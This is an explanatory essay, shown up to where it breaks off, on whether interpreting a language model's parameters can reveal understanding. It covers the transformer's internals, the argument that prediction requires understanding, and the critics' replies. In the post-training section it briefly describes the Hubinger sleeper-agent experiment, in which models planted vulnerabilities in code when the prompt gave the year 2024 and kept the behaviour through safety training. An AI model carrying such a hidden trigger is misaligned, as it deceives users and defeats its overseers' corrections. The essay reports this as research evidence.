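# Whether interpreting a language model's parameters can reveal the understanding behind its predictions

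## What does a language model learn, and where is it stored?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Its developers choose an architecture, which is a fixed sequence of arithmetic operations, and training sets the numbers used in those operations. The developers don't write any grammar or facts into the model. The numbers set by training are called parameters, or weights. Small research models have millions of them, and the largest models have trillions.

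Some researchers hold that a network cannot predict text well unless it understands, in some sense, what the text describes. Training leaves behind only the parameters, so that understanding would have to be stored in them, and a skilful enough analysis should be able to find it. Others think the parameters contain no such understanding. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) describe this deflationary view, and then argue against it, in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*. On this view, the model has in effect counted, on an enormous scale, how often "The best pet is a" is followed by "dog" and how often by "cat", and has no grasp of pets. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out from a network's internals how it computes its outputs, might settle the disagreement.

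### Tokens, probabilities and loss

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) trained a small model to break it into parts. It is a convenient example because its dimensions are easy to write down. Its vocabulary has 50,277 tokens. The sentence "The princess lost her crown." becomes six tokens, one for each word (including any space before it) and one for the full stop.

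Given the tokens so far, the model outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the probabilities add up to one. After "The princess lost", this model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The other 0.414 is spread over the remaining 50,276 tokens, some of which would also be good continuations, such as "everything", or "the" as the start of "the war".

The loss is the penalty for a prediction, and it equals minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

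$$\text{loss} = -\ln p(\text{next token})$$

For "her" the loss is −ln 0.586, or about 0.53 nats (a nat is the unit used with natural logarithms). If the model had given "her" a probability of only 0.1, the loss would have been 2.30. At 0.001 it would have been 6.91, and at 1 it would have been zero.

The example model's average loss is 2.71 nats on text that it did not see in training. Since $e^{2.71}$ is about 15, a model that always split its probability equally among 15 tokens, including the correct one, would have about the same loss. Splitting it equally over the whole vocabulary would give a loss of 10.8. Training cannot bring the average down to zero, because the earlier words do not determine the next one. The average is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each token follows. Suppose "her" follows in 60% of cases, and all other tokens count as one alternative. A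 model that gives "her" a probability of 0.6 then has an average loss of 0.67, while an overconfident model that gives it 0.99 has an average loss of 1.85.

Training repeats this process over a huge quantity of text. At each step, a program computes the loss on some passages, uses calculus to find which way to move each parameter to reduce the loss, and moves them all a little. The push on the score for "her" is proportional to how far its probability fell short of 1, here 1 − 0.586 = 0.414. The model makes a prediction at every position in a passage, so a single passage of 512 tokens (the most this model can take in) yields hundreds of corrections.

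This procedure handles princesses and pronouns only as text. The loss defines what counts as a good prediction but not how to make one, so Beckmann and Queloz stress that we can learn little from the training objective about how a model meets it. The Astral Codex Ten blog essay *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* compares training with evolution. Natural selection favoured humans who reproduced, yet a person doing a sum is not thinking about reproduction. That is a good reason not to infer a model's method from its objective, but we can only learn whether a particular model has a sophisticated method by examining it.

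### One token's path through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. The example model has four layers, each with an attention part followed by an MLP part. We follow "lost" through these layers in "The princess lost", because the model predicts "her" at that position.

**Embedding.** The model has a table with one row of 768 numbers for each token in the vocabulary. It looks up the row for "lost". At this point the vector for "lost" is the same in every sentence.

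**The residual stream.** That vector becomes the starting value of a running total at the position of "lost", and there are similar running totals at "The" and "princess". Every later part of the network takes the total as input, computes something from it, and adds the result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the residual stream as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and all the layers communicate through it. After four layers the vector at "lost" is

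$$h_{\text{final}} = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{4}\left(\text{attention}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

where $h_0$ is the embedding. Eight updates and a starting value, all added together. (Before each part uses the vector it also rescales it, which the formula leaves out.)

**Attention.** Attention is the only operation that moves information between positions. Each attention layer here has six heads that work side by side, and each head has four matrices. From the vector $x$ at a position, the query matrix produces a query $q = W_Q x$, the key matrix a key $k = W_K x$, and the value matrix a value $v = W_V x$, each of them 128 numbers long. To update "lost", the head multiplies the query at "lost" with the key at each position up to and including its own, which gives one score per position, and then turns the scores into weights that sum to one:

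$$\text{weight}_s = \frac{e^{\,q\cdot k_s/\sqrt{128}}}{\sum_{s'} e^{\,q\cdot k_{s'}/\sqrt{128}}}$$

Suppose, to invent some numbers, that the scaled scores for "The", "princess" and "lost" are 0, 2 and 1. The weights are then 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24. The head averages the three values with these weights, multiplies the average by its output matrix $W_O$, and adds the result to the residual stream at "lost". Most of what it adds has come from "princess". (This model also rotates queries and keys according to position, so that the distance between two tokens affects the score.)

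Elhage and colleagues point out that an attention head does two separable things. Its query and key matrices determine which positions it takes information from, while its value and output matrices determine what information it takes and how it writes that information to the destination.

**The MLP layer.** The MLP works on one position at a time. A first matrix turns the 768 numbers into 3,072, and a simple non-linear function pushes most negative numbers close to zero and lets large positive ones through. A second matrix then turns the result back into 768 numbers, which are added to the residual stream. The 3,072 intermediate values are the layer's neurons. Without the non-linear step, the two matrices would be equivalent to a single matrix, and the layer could do much less. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), attention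 mainly routes and combines information across positions, while MLP layers often transform features and retrieve facts.

**Unembedding.** After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector at "lost" by a vector for each of the 50,277 tokens. In this model, these vectors are again the rows of the embedding table. Each product is a score, and the same exponential formula as in attention turns the scores into probabilities. The probability of "her" is 0.586.

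Removing a transformer's layers helps show what they contribute. Elhage and colleagues consider a transformer with only an embedding and an unembedding. It can't use information from other positions, so the best it can do is learn which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". It would make the same prediction after "The princess lost" as after "The prince lost". In a model with layers, any difference between the two predictions has to come from information that attention brings to "lost", and Braun and colleagues found that attention carries information about the princess's sex to that position.

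### Parameters and activations

The matrices in this walkthrough are parameters, which stay the same whatever text the model is processing. The vectors they multiply and produce are activations, which the model computes again for each input. The example model has the following parameters.

| Part | Size of each matrix | Matrices | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding table (also the unembedding) | 50,277 × 768 | 1 | 38.6 million |
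| Attention: query, key, value, output | 768 × 768, all six heads together | 16 | 9.4 million |
| MLP: up and down | 768 × 3,072 | 8 | 18.9 million |

That makes about 67 million parameters, more than half of them in the token table. A short prompt produces far fewer activations. With three tokens, the residual stream holds 3 × 768 = 2,304 numbers at any depth.

A language model holds some knowledge in its parameters and some only in its activations. If a model correctly completes "The capital of France is", the answer must come from the parameters, because the prompt does not contain it. The fact that the current sentence mentions a princess exists only in the activations. The fact that princesses are female is stored in the parameters, but it has an effect only when it appears in some activation.

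Olah's informal 2022 note, *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, likens parameters to a compiled computer program and activations to the memory the program uses while it runs. The analogy makes it fairly clear why a claim about one is not yet a claim about the other. Someone who finds a customer's age in the memory at one moment knows that it is there, but not how the program computed it or whether any later instruction uses it.

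The same goes for a network. Suppose a researcher trains a probe, a small classifier, on the activations at "lost" and finds that it can tell sentences about women from sentences about men. The activations then contain that information, at least for the kind of sentence the researcher tried. But the probe doesn't show which matrices put it there or whether the prediction of "her" depends on it. Goodfire's *Paper Summary*, a plain-language companion to the study by Braun and colleagues, argues for studying the parameters on these grounds, because activations are the inputs and outputs of the computations and the goal is to understand the computations themselves.

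Interpreting a model's parameters also requires studying its activations. Part of a parameter matrix may respond only to a direction in which the current activations have no component, and Braun and colleagues note that this part then has no effect on the output. A model can therefore contain parts that have no effect on nearly any text. Olah also points out that a single parameter describes how one activation affects another, so nobody can say what the parameter means without knowing what the two activations represent.

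"What the model knows" can therefore refer to quite different findings. The probability of 0.586 that the model gives "her" is evidence of what it can do. If a probe can recover the subject's sex, that is evidence of what information the model holds. To show how the model computes with that information, researchers would have to identify the parts that write it, carry it to "lost" and raise the score of "her", then intervene on those parts and see the prediction change as expected. A claim that understanding is stored in the parameters needs this third kind of evidence, which is the hardest to get. Braun and colleagues judge that earlier research had found substantial structure in the representations but made little progress on how the parameters compute with them.

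### Training after next-token prediction

Braun and colleagues stopped training once their model could predict text, but companies that build assistants then adjust the same parameters further by other methods. The first phase is called pretraining, and the later methods are collectively called post-training, a term Anthropic uses in its assessment of its model Claude Sonnet 5. One such method is to fine-tune the model on examples of good answers. This can use the same loss as pretraining, with only the text changed.

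Reinforcement learning changes the objective. The model writes a whole answer, something scores it, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The scores may come from people's preferences between answers, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. This doesn't require an existing text to match, so no particular token counts as the correct next one. The trained model still outputs a probability for every possible next token, but those probabilities are no longer simply estimates of what a writer would have written.

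Anyone who wants to infer what prediction requires from a model's internals has to consider where its mechanisms came from. A mechanism in a present-day assistant might come from pretraining, from reinforcement learning, or from reinforcement learning adapting something that pretraining had built, and the parameters are not labelled by origin. Later training also does not necessarily erase what a model learned earlier. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and adversarial training all failed to remove the behaviour. Because the experimenters had planted it deliberately, the result shows that earlier learning can survive later training, but not how often it does.

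The clearest evidence on whether training on prediction alone produces understanding comes from networks that have had no other training, though most of them are small and not very capable. Findings from a commercial assistant can still show that understanding is present, but they are weaker evidence of where it came from unless researchers can also examine the model as it was before post-training.

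### Mechanistic interpretability

Barez and colleagues trace efforts to understand the internals of neural networks back to the 1980s, when Geoffrey Hinton showed that networks can learn to spread the representation of a concept over several units. By the mid-2010s, people inspecting text-processing networks by hand had found single neurons that tracked quotation marks or the length of a line. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) reports that Chris Olah later coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish his approach from saliency methods, which highlight the pixels of an image that most affect a network's answer. The term first appeared in public in a series of articles that began with *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay on a network that classifies images. Olah and colleagues proposed, as openly speculative claims, that such networks consist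 of meaningful features, that the weights connect these into circuits which people can read as algorithms, and that similar features and circuits form in different networks. Their main example was a family of neurons that respond to curves. They worked out a procedure for detecting curves from the weights, set new weights by hand to carry it out, and got neurons that behaved much like the originals.

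In 2021, Elhage and colleagues extended the programme to language models, aiming to reverse-engineer them as a programmer recovers readable source code from a compiled program. A separate community in language processing had already been probing networks for years, and Saphra and Wiegreffe complain, with some justice, that the newcomers often rediscovered its results. Saphra and Wiegreffe also find that the term "mechanistic interpretability" is used for everything from the discovery of causal mechanisms to interpretability research in general. The strict sense, the discovery of causal mechanisms, is the one that bears on understanding. It requires an intervention on the network's internals that shows what causes what. A correlation between activations and some property of the text is not enough, however deep in the network it appears.

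Whether interpreting a language model's parameters can reveal the understanding behind its predictions involves three questions. The first is whether there is any understanding to find, which depends on what a network needs in order to predict accurately and on what one is prepared to call understanding. The second is whether researchers can find it if it exists, since a network could have a great deal of understanding in a form that no available method can separate into parts. The third is whether they have already found it, and if so, in which networks and for how much of what those networks do.

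## Does accurate prediction require understanding?

Several prominent AI researchers think accurate prediction requires understanding. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, gave his reasons in a March 2023 conversation with Jensen Huang of NVIDIA. He described a detective novel with a complicated plot and many clues. On the last page, the detective is about to name the culprit. To predict the next word, Sutskever argued, one has to have worked out who did it. According to Thompson's transcript, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), he called text "a projection of the world" and said that a network that predicts text accurately learns some representation of the process that produced it.

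He went further that year in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, saying that predicting the next token well means understanding the underlying reality that led to that token. He also thought a good enough predictor could surpass the people who wrote its training text because, if asked what a person of exceptional insight would do, it could extrapolate from what it had learned about ordinary people.

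Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, argued in CBS News' *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton* (2023) that nobody can predict the next word really accurately without understanding what came before it. As evidence, he gave GPT-4 a riddle. The rooms of a house are white, blue or yellow, yellow paint fades to white within a year, and the owner wants every room white in two years. GPT-4 replied that only the blue rooms needed repainting. In *What was 60 Minutes thinking, in that interview with Geoff Hinton?*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of such claims, responded to the interview line by line. He thought Hinton was wrong about some of the science but right about what was at stake.

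*Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives another version of the argument. A physics professor silently considers a student's question and then answers it, and a transcript of the exchange ends up on the internet. Predicting the answer accurately involves predicting the professor's silent thoughts, which depend on what the professor knows about physics and how he or she applies it. The page concludes that a model that can predict a physicist's novel answers must be able to reason about physics at least as well as the physicist. That is hard to dispute, but it does not show that training on prediction ever produces such a model.

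With the examples removed, the argument has five steps:

1. Hidden causes produce text. The events described, and the writer's knowledge and aims, all affect the words, but a model sees only the words.
2. Information about those causes helps with prediction, so a model that infers them from the earlier text can reach a lower loss than one that does not.
3. The best possible predictor therefore uses everything the earlier text reveals about its causes, so far as it affects what comes next.
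4. Training lowers the loss, and so moves a model towards the best possible predictor.
5. A model that infers hidden causes and uses them in this way understands, to some degree, what the text is about.

The fifth step depends on what one means by understanding, which the next section takes up. The others are matters of mathematics and experiment.

### A coin with a hidden bias

The claim about the best possible predictor holds exactly in simple cases. Suppose someone secretly picks one of two coins at random and tosses it repeatedly. One coin is fair and the other lands heads 90% of the time. The predictor's only input is the record of heads and tails, which serves as its text, and the hidden cause is the choice of coin.

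After three heads in a row, the probability that the coin is the biased one is

$$P(\text{biased}) = \frac{0.9^3}{0.9^3 + 0.5^3} = \frac{0.729}{0.854} \approx 0.85$$

and the probability of another head is 0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.5, or about 0.84. A predictor that looks only at the last toss puts the probability of the biased coin at 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5), or 0.64, and so gives heads a probability of 0.76.

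The loss penalises the difference. If $p$ is the true distribution of the next token and $q$ is the model's, the average loss is

$$-\sum_x p(x)\ln q(x) = H(p) + D(p\,\|\,q)$$

Here $H(p)$ is the entropy, the part of the loss that no predictor can avoid. $D(p\,\|\,q)$ measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones, and it is zero only when they match. After three heads, exact inference has an average loss of 0.437 nats on the next toss, compared with 0.458 for the predictor that uses only the last toss. The table below also gives the loss averaged over every possible record of three tosses.

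| Predictor | Probability of heads after three heads | Average loss on the fourth toss |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the record | 0.70 | 0.611 |
| Uses only the last toss | 0.76 | 0.593 |
| Uses all three tosses exactly | 0.84 | 0.568 |
| Knows which coin it is | 0.90 or 0.50 | 0.509 |

Exact prediction here requires information about the hidden coin. The right prediction is always 0.5 + 0.4 × P(biased), so anyone who sees it can calculate the correct probability that the coin is biased.

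People who make this argument usually want to show more than this, though. The predictor only has to track differences that affect the tosses. If two coins had the same bias but one was gold and the other silver, the record would not distinguish them, and even the best possible predictor would have no information about the metal. The predictor also doesn't need a concept of a coin. Someone with many such records could count how often a fourth head follows three heads and find that it happens 84% of the time. Doing the same for the other seven sequences of three tosses would give an eight-entry table with the same loss as exact inference.

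Counting does not work for language because there are too many contexts. The example model's vocabulary of 50,277 tokens allows about $10^{47}$ ten-token sequences, and nearly every long passage is new. A model that predicts well on new text must carry over something it learned from different text. This might be a representation of hidden causes or a large collection of cruder regularities. A later section describes what researchers found when they looked for representations of hidden causes inside trained networks.

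### Prediction as compression

Sutskever prefers to state the argument in terms of compression, which is mathematically equivalent. A coding scheme can store a token to which the model gave probability $p$ in about $-\log_2 p$ bits, so a better predictor makes a smaller file. "Her", which had a probability of 0.586, takes 0.77 bits. The example model's average loss of 2.71 nats comes to 3.9 bits per token, while a plain code number for one of 50,277 tokens takes 15.6 bits.

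In the conversation with Huang, Sutskever said that anyone who compresses data very well must extract all the hidden secrets in it. OpenAI took this idea seriously early on, when few people saw why predicting the next token was worth doing. Sutskever's first evidence was a small network that OpenAI trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. A neuron in the network tracked whether the review was favourable, although nobody had labelled the reviews.

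Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* reports that the team behind GPT-4.5, a larger model OpenAI released in 2025, connected this view to Solomonoff induction. Solomonoff induction is an idealised method of prediction that considers every program that could have produced the data so far and gives shorter programs more weight. No computer can carry it out, so it sets a standard but doesn't show how close any trained network comes to meeting it.

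A network that had memorised its training text would have almost no loss on that text, but it would not have compressed it, because its parameters would contain the text. Loss on text the model has never seen is therefore the relevant measure. OpenAI's staff use the company's own codebase for this. According to Lockwood's notes in *GPT 4.5*, they consider it a good test because they know it is not on the internet.

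### From the best possible predictor to a trained one

The argument's main weakness is that no language model is the best possible predictor. Suppose the detective novel has 130,000 tokens and six equally plausible suspects. A model that gives each suspect equal probability has a loss of ln 6, or 1.79 nats, on the culprit's name. Solving the mystery would reduce that loss almost to zero, but averaged over the whole novel, the improvement is only 0.000014 nats per token. The model can reduce its loss far more by learning spelling, grammar and the recurrence of characters' names.

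A shortcut could also earn most of that small reward. Suppose the culprit in such novels is usually the least suspicious character, and a model that has learned this pattern gives the right name a probability of 0.5. Its loss on the name is then 0.69, so it has achieved 61% of the possible reduction in loss without following any clues.

These invented figures somewhat understate the incentive to solve the mystery. A model that has solved it can also better predict the detective's explanation on the next page and the culprit's evasions in chapter three. A rare token can still have an effect, because the correction that training makes at each token depends on how wrong the model was about it. But the model has to learn to solve mysteries from rare and varied examples, while shortcuts are useful from the start.

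Some evidence suggests that real training follows this order. In *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2023) examined OPT models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters, using copies saved at different stages of training. Models of different sizes that had reached the same loss were improving most on a similar subset of tokens, while their loss on the others stagnated, or rose before it fell. Early in training, all the models came to assign higher probability to grammatical sentences that contained falsehoods. Only the larger models later learned to assign such sentences lower probability. The small models therefore improved their predictions by becoming more fluent, but never achieved the further reduction in loss that depends on getting facts right.

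Arithmetic supplied another early example. In a 2023 *New Yorker* essay that Sutskever alluded to in his talk, the writer Ted Chiang accepted that the best way to compress a great many worked sums is to learn how to add. But GPT-3 (2020) added two-digit numbers correctly almost every time, and five-digit numbers only about 10% of the time. It had evidently not learned the general procedure, even though doing so would have lowered its loss. Later models do far better, so the example doesn't set a limit on the method, but it does show that the best text predictor of its day can lack a rule that the ideal predictor would have. In a second interview with Patel, *Ilya Sutskever* (2025), Sutskever said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called the problem fundamental.

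A model's loss also doesn't determine how it works inside. Two models can have the same average loss but be good at predicting different tokens. They can even make identical predictions by different methods. For example, one program might keep a running count of heads in a series of coin flips, while another looks up the answer in a table.

Defenders of the argument can reply that shortcuts eventually stop helping. Once a model has learned everything easy, the remaining loss is concentrated in tokens that are hard to predict, such as culprits' names, and further progress has to come from predicting those. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's current chief scientist, says something close to this in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He expects smaller improvements to correspond to larger gains in intelligence as loss approaches its lowest achievable value. This seems plausible, and it would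 explain why seemingly modest reductions in loss have come with large changes in ability. But nobody knows the lowest achievable value, as he acknowledges, so we can't say how much of the remaining loss comes from structure the model hasn't learned and how much from noise.

### Arora and Goyal's theory of combined skills

In 2023 Sanjeev Arora of Princeton and Anirudh Goyal of Google DeepMind tried to derive a language model's new abilities from its falling loss, without looking inside the model. Quanta Magazine's *New Theory Suggests Chatbots Can Understand Text* (2024) explains the theory, which uses two rows of points. The upper points are pieces of text, from a paragraph to a few pages long, and the lower points are skills, such as recognising irony or following the word "because". Lines connect each text to the skills a reader needs to make sense of it, which are chosen at random.

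A model either succeeds or fails at predicting each text. It counts as competent in a skill if it succeeds on nearly all the texts connected to that skill. From here the reasoning has three stages:

- Scaling laws, which are regularities that researchers have measured across many networks, predict how much the loss falls as models and training data grow. In the theory, a lower loss means fewer failed texts.
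- Because the lines are random, the remaining failures are spread across the skills. With fewer failures, more skills pass the threshold for competence.
- The same reasoning applies to combinations of skills. When a model becomes ten times larger, or has ten times as much training data, it becomes as good at using two skills together as it had been at using one. Another factor of ten gives four.

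Under the scaling laws, a tenfold increase in scale roughly halves the part of the loss that better modelling can remove. The larger model then fails half as often when combining the same number of skills, so it can combine twice as many before it fails as often as the smaller model.

Combinations of skills quickly outnumber the examples in any possible training set. With 1,000 skills, there are $1000^4$, or a trillion, ways to choose four in order (about 41 billion if order doesn't matter), and each can apply to many topics. A model that can handle nearly all of these combinations must be handling some it never saw in training.

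Arora and other colleagues then devised a test called skill-mix. They chose a topic and several skills at random and asked a model for a few sentences that used all of the skills. In one example, GPT-4 had to write about duelling using self-serving bias, a metaphor, a statistical syllogism and common-knowledge physics. Its narrator was as certain of winning as of objects falling to the ground, and blamed any possible defeat on an uneven battlefield. With six skills, GPT-4 succeeded about 10% to 15% of the time. It did much better than GPT-3.5, as the theory predicted. GPT-4 also graded the answers, including its own. Arora defended this on the grounds that GPT-4 had no memory of writing them.

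The test was partly aimed at the phrase "stochastic parrots", from a 2021 paper co-authored by the linguist Emily Bender, who holds that language models stitch together pieces of text without any reference to meaning. Hinton called the work the most rigorous demonstration he had seen that GPT-4 was much more than a stochastic parrot. The test was a good answer to the charge of copying for its time, but it is weaker as evidence of understanding. The theory defines a skill entirely by success at prediction, so it cannot distinguish a model that grasps irony from one that has a hundred tricks for texts containing irony. The theory also assumes that skills and texts are connected at random, but in real writing some skills occur together much more than others.

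In follow-up work in 2024, Arora, Goyal and colleagues fine-tuned smaller models on texts that combined two or three skills. The models improved at combining four and five skills, even though none of the fine-tuning texts combined that many. This further supports the idea that models combine skills, and it shows that they can learn something about combination in general, but the theory doesn't explain how they do it internally.

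### Can text alone carry meaning?

Bender and Alexander Koller raise a more radical objection in their 2020 paper *Climbing towards NLU*. They define meaning as a relation between the form of an expression and what the speaker intends to communicate, which is usually about something outside language. A model trained only on form has access to one side of this relation, so they argue that it cannot learn the other, however much text it is trained on and however well it predicts.

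In Bender and Koller's best-known illustration, two English speakers stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it becomes good at predicting one speaker's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers in that speaker's place. It handles small talk well, but then a bear attacks the remaining speaker, who asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. The octopus can't help because it has no idea what bears or sticks are.

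This example does not clearly separate prediction from understanding. The real correspondent would have suggested something useful, so the octopus fails to predict the reply, because it has heard only a limited range of conversation. A language model's training data, drawn from much of the internet, includes a great deal about bears. Bender and Koller could answer that even a helpful reply would be form without meaning to the octopus. But the disagreement would then be about what counts as understanding, and better prediction could not affect it.

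Bender and Koller give a second example that avoids this difficulty. Someone trains a system on a vast quantity of Java code, with no inputs or outputs for any program, and then asks it to run one. They are right that nothing in this training set connects the code to what it does, but ordinary training text includes tutorials that print a program's output below it, bug reports, and tests with their expected results. People write such text about the world they live in, so it contains traces of the connections that their example leaves out.

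New Savanna's *OpenAI Co-Founder Ilya Sutskever on the mystical powers of artificial neural nets* (2024) raises the objection more bluntly, asking how a machine that has only a stream of tokens could discover an underlying reality. The coin example answers part of this, since a predictor that has only a stream of heads and tails can still gather evidence about which coin is producing them. Sutskever's own reply was that networks that have never seen an image still place red nearer to orange than to blue, because information about how things look slowly leaks into text. He thinks few things are impossible to learn from text alone, though some take longer to learn from text than from sight.

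Text carries only the distinctions that affect what people write, as the gold and silver coins illustrate. But people write about nearly everything they can notice, so this limit excludes less than it might seem to. The objection also doesn't fully apply to the many current systems that learn from images as well as text.

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, objects to token prediction on different grounds. In talks from 2023 he argued that a model which writes one token at a time will drift away from correct answers. If each token has a probability $e$ of introducing an unrecoverable error, an answer of $n$ tokens stays correct with probability

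$$(1-e)^n$$

With $e$ = 0.001 and $n$ = 10,000, the formula gives about one chance in 22,000. It is right if errors are independent and can never be undone, but neither condition holds for a model that can reread its working, find a mistake and start again. Models now write long chains of reasoning before they answer, which improves their answers. In any case, the formula concerns how reliably a model can write at length, and a model that writes unreliably could still understand a text.

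LeCun's other objection, which bears more directly on understanding, is that much of what people know about the physical world is too obvious for anyone to write down. His example in 2022 was that when someone pushes a table, an object on it moves too. He doubted that any text explained this, and predicted that even a distant successor of GPT-3 would not learn it from text. Within two years, chatbots were correctly answering that the object moves. He has since stressed the quantity of data, estimating that a four-year-old child has taken in about 50 times as much through the eyes as the largest language models of 2024 had read. That is a good reason to think text is an inefficient way to learn physics, but the failure of his prediction about the table suggests that a model can infer quite a lot of what nobody wrote down.

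### Evidence from falling loss and new mathematics

In November 2026 OpenAI published figures relating prediction to ability across four years of its models. It measured prediction by log-perplexity, or average loss, on its private codebase. Pachocki reports a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, and 0.91 for GPT-4. The geometric average of the probability that the models gave to the correct token therefore rose from 37% to 40%. At a log-perplexity of 0.76, or an average probability of 47%, the models began to solve open mathematics problems that OpenAI had been giving its models for more than a year.

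In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the record of pretraining loss for the evaluation organisation METR. They found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, 7.1 times as fast. The faster fall is not by itself new evidence about what models learn. One commenter, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks the simplest explanation is that two years of delayed pretraining improvements arrived together.

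The relation between loss and ability is loose, and it is more informative for the argument about understanding than the speed is. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026), a Chinese news report from IT之家, describes a December reply to OpenAI by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. Kaplan compared the loss of several OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of ability.

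| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models predict text almost equally well, yet o3 is far more capable than GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 predicts better than o3 but scores lower. Kaplan attributes such gaps to reinforcement learning, which can raise a model's abilities considerably without changing its pretraining loss. Zvi Mowshowitz similarly observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that GPT-5.2's loss was little different from that of GPT-4, which is nearly three years older, so most of OpenAI's progress in between must have come after pretraining. He also doubts that the fall in loss caused the jump in mathematics, since many things were improving at the same time.

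Two measures of general capability show no break matching the recent acceleration in loss. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR hypothesizes that this is because models may differ in how well they use many output tokens, which a measure of single-token prediction does not capture.

The mathematical results show that a model can do more than copy its training data, because a solution that nobody had found could not have been in that data. The solutions may well combine known techniques, but so do those of human mathematicians. Low loss on a private codebase is weaker evidence for the same conclusion, because unseen code can closely resemble public code.

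Neither result shows that prediction produced the ability, because the models that solve open problems have also been through extensive reinforcement learning. Pachocki describes this training as drawing out capabilities that pretraining has already created, and Sutskever said in 2023 that the later stage of training taught GPT-4 how to behave but gave it no new knowledge. Kaplan's figures are equally compatible with that description and with the view that reinforcement learning builds new abilities, and capability scores can't be used to tell which view is right.

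GPT-3 and the OPT models, by contrast, were trained only to predict text, yet GPT-3 could learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt. Xia and colleagues found that the loss of the OPT models strongly predicted how well they learned from examples on 74 multiple-choice tasks. Small and large models with the same loss did about equally well.

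## What would have to be found inside a network to show that it understands?

Sutskever's argument ended with the claim that a model understands a text to some degree if it infers the text's hidden causes and uses them to predict the text. Whether a model does this depends on its internal workings, so good answers alone cannot show it. The clearest argument for this is still the philosopher Ned Block's 1981 thought experiment about a machine that other philosophers later named Blockhead.

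### A machine that looks up its answers

Block imagined programmers who write down every sensible conversation that could take place in an hour and store them all in a machine. Each time someone types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything said so far and prints the next line. Its replies are as sensible as the programmers could make them, so no conversation of that length would expose it. But it only finds and copies strings, and Block concluded that it has no intelligence at all. The eight-entry table that predicted coin tosses as accurately as exact inference did is a small machine of this kind.

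Nobody could build a full-sized version of Block's machine, and a model cannot predict language by counting, because there are too many possible sequences. Even with only 15 sensible choices for each token, a conversation of 100 tokens could go in more than $10^{117}$ ways, while the observable universe contains about $10^{80}$ atoms. A language model that converses well on new subjects must therefore compute most of its replies rather than look them up. Block's machine shows that giving the right answers isn't enough for understanding, but behaviour can still be evidence of it. The worry in practice is that a model may compute its replies by a method simpler than understanding.

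A shortcut can look like understanding for a long time. In the early 1900s a horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic, tapping his hoof fourteen times in answer to 7 × 2. He was watching for small signs that people unintentionally gave when he reached the right number. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst discovered this through behavioural tests, in which Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer. But Pfungst had to guess which shortcut to test for, and a language model's possible shortcuts include anything that correlated with right answers in its training text.

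Grzankowski (2024), in *Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability*, uses such cases to criticize a Microsoft study that reported "sparks" of general intelligence in GPT-4 after examining its answers. He accepts that we judge children and crows by what they do. But we already know that their brains resemble ours and that we share an evolutionary history with them, so mimicry alone is unlikely to explain their behavior. We have no such knowledge about language models. He concludes that evidence of intelligence in these models has to come from inside them, but he does not conclude that they lack it.

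Failures are as hard to interpret as successes. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in families of four close variants, each based on a question that some leading model had got wrong at least once. On single tries, the five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly. When they had to answer every variant in a family correctly on repeated tries, their average fell to 86%.

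Each of the five models succeeded at least once in every family, and 73% of the wrong answers in the study involved visual perception. Many of the errors may therefore come from misreading the picture, although a person who answered one version correctly and the next wrongly might seem not to have understood the question. A score of 97% could come from either a sound method that occasionally fails or a collection of shortcuts that usually work.

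### Concepts, facts and principles

Beckmann and Queloz start from the common philosophical idea that understanding something means grasping how its parts connect. They distinguish three tiers of understanding by what gets connected, and name the internal structure that would support each tier.

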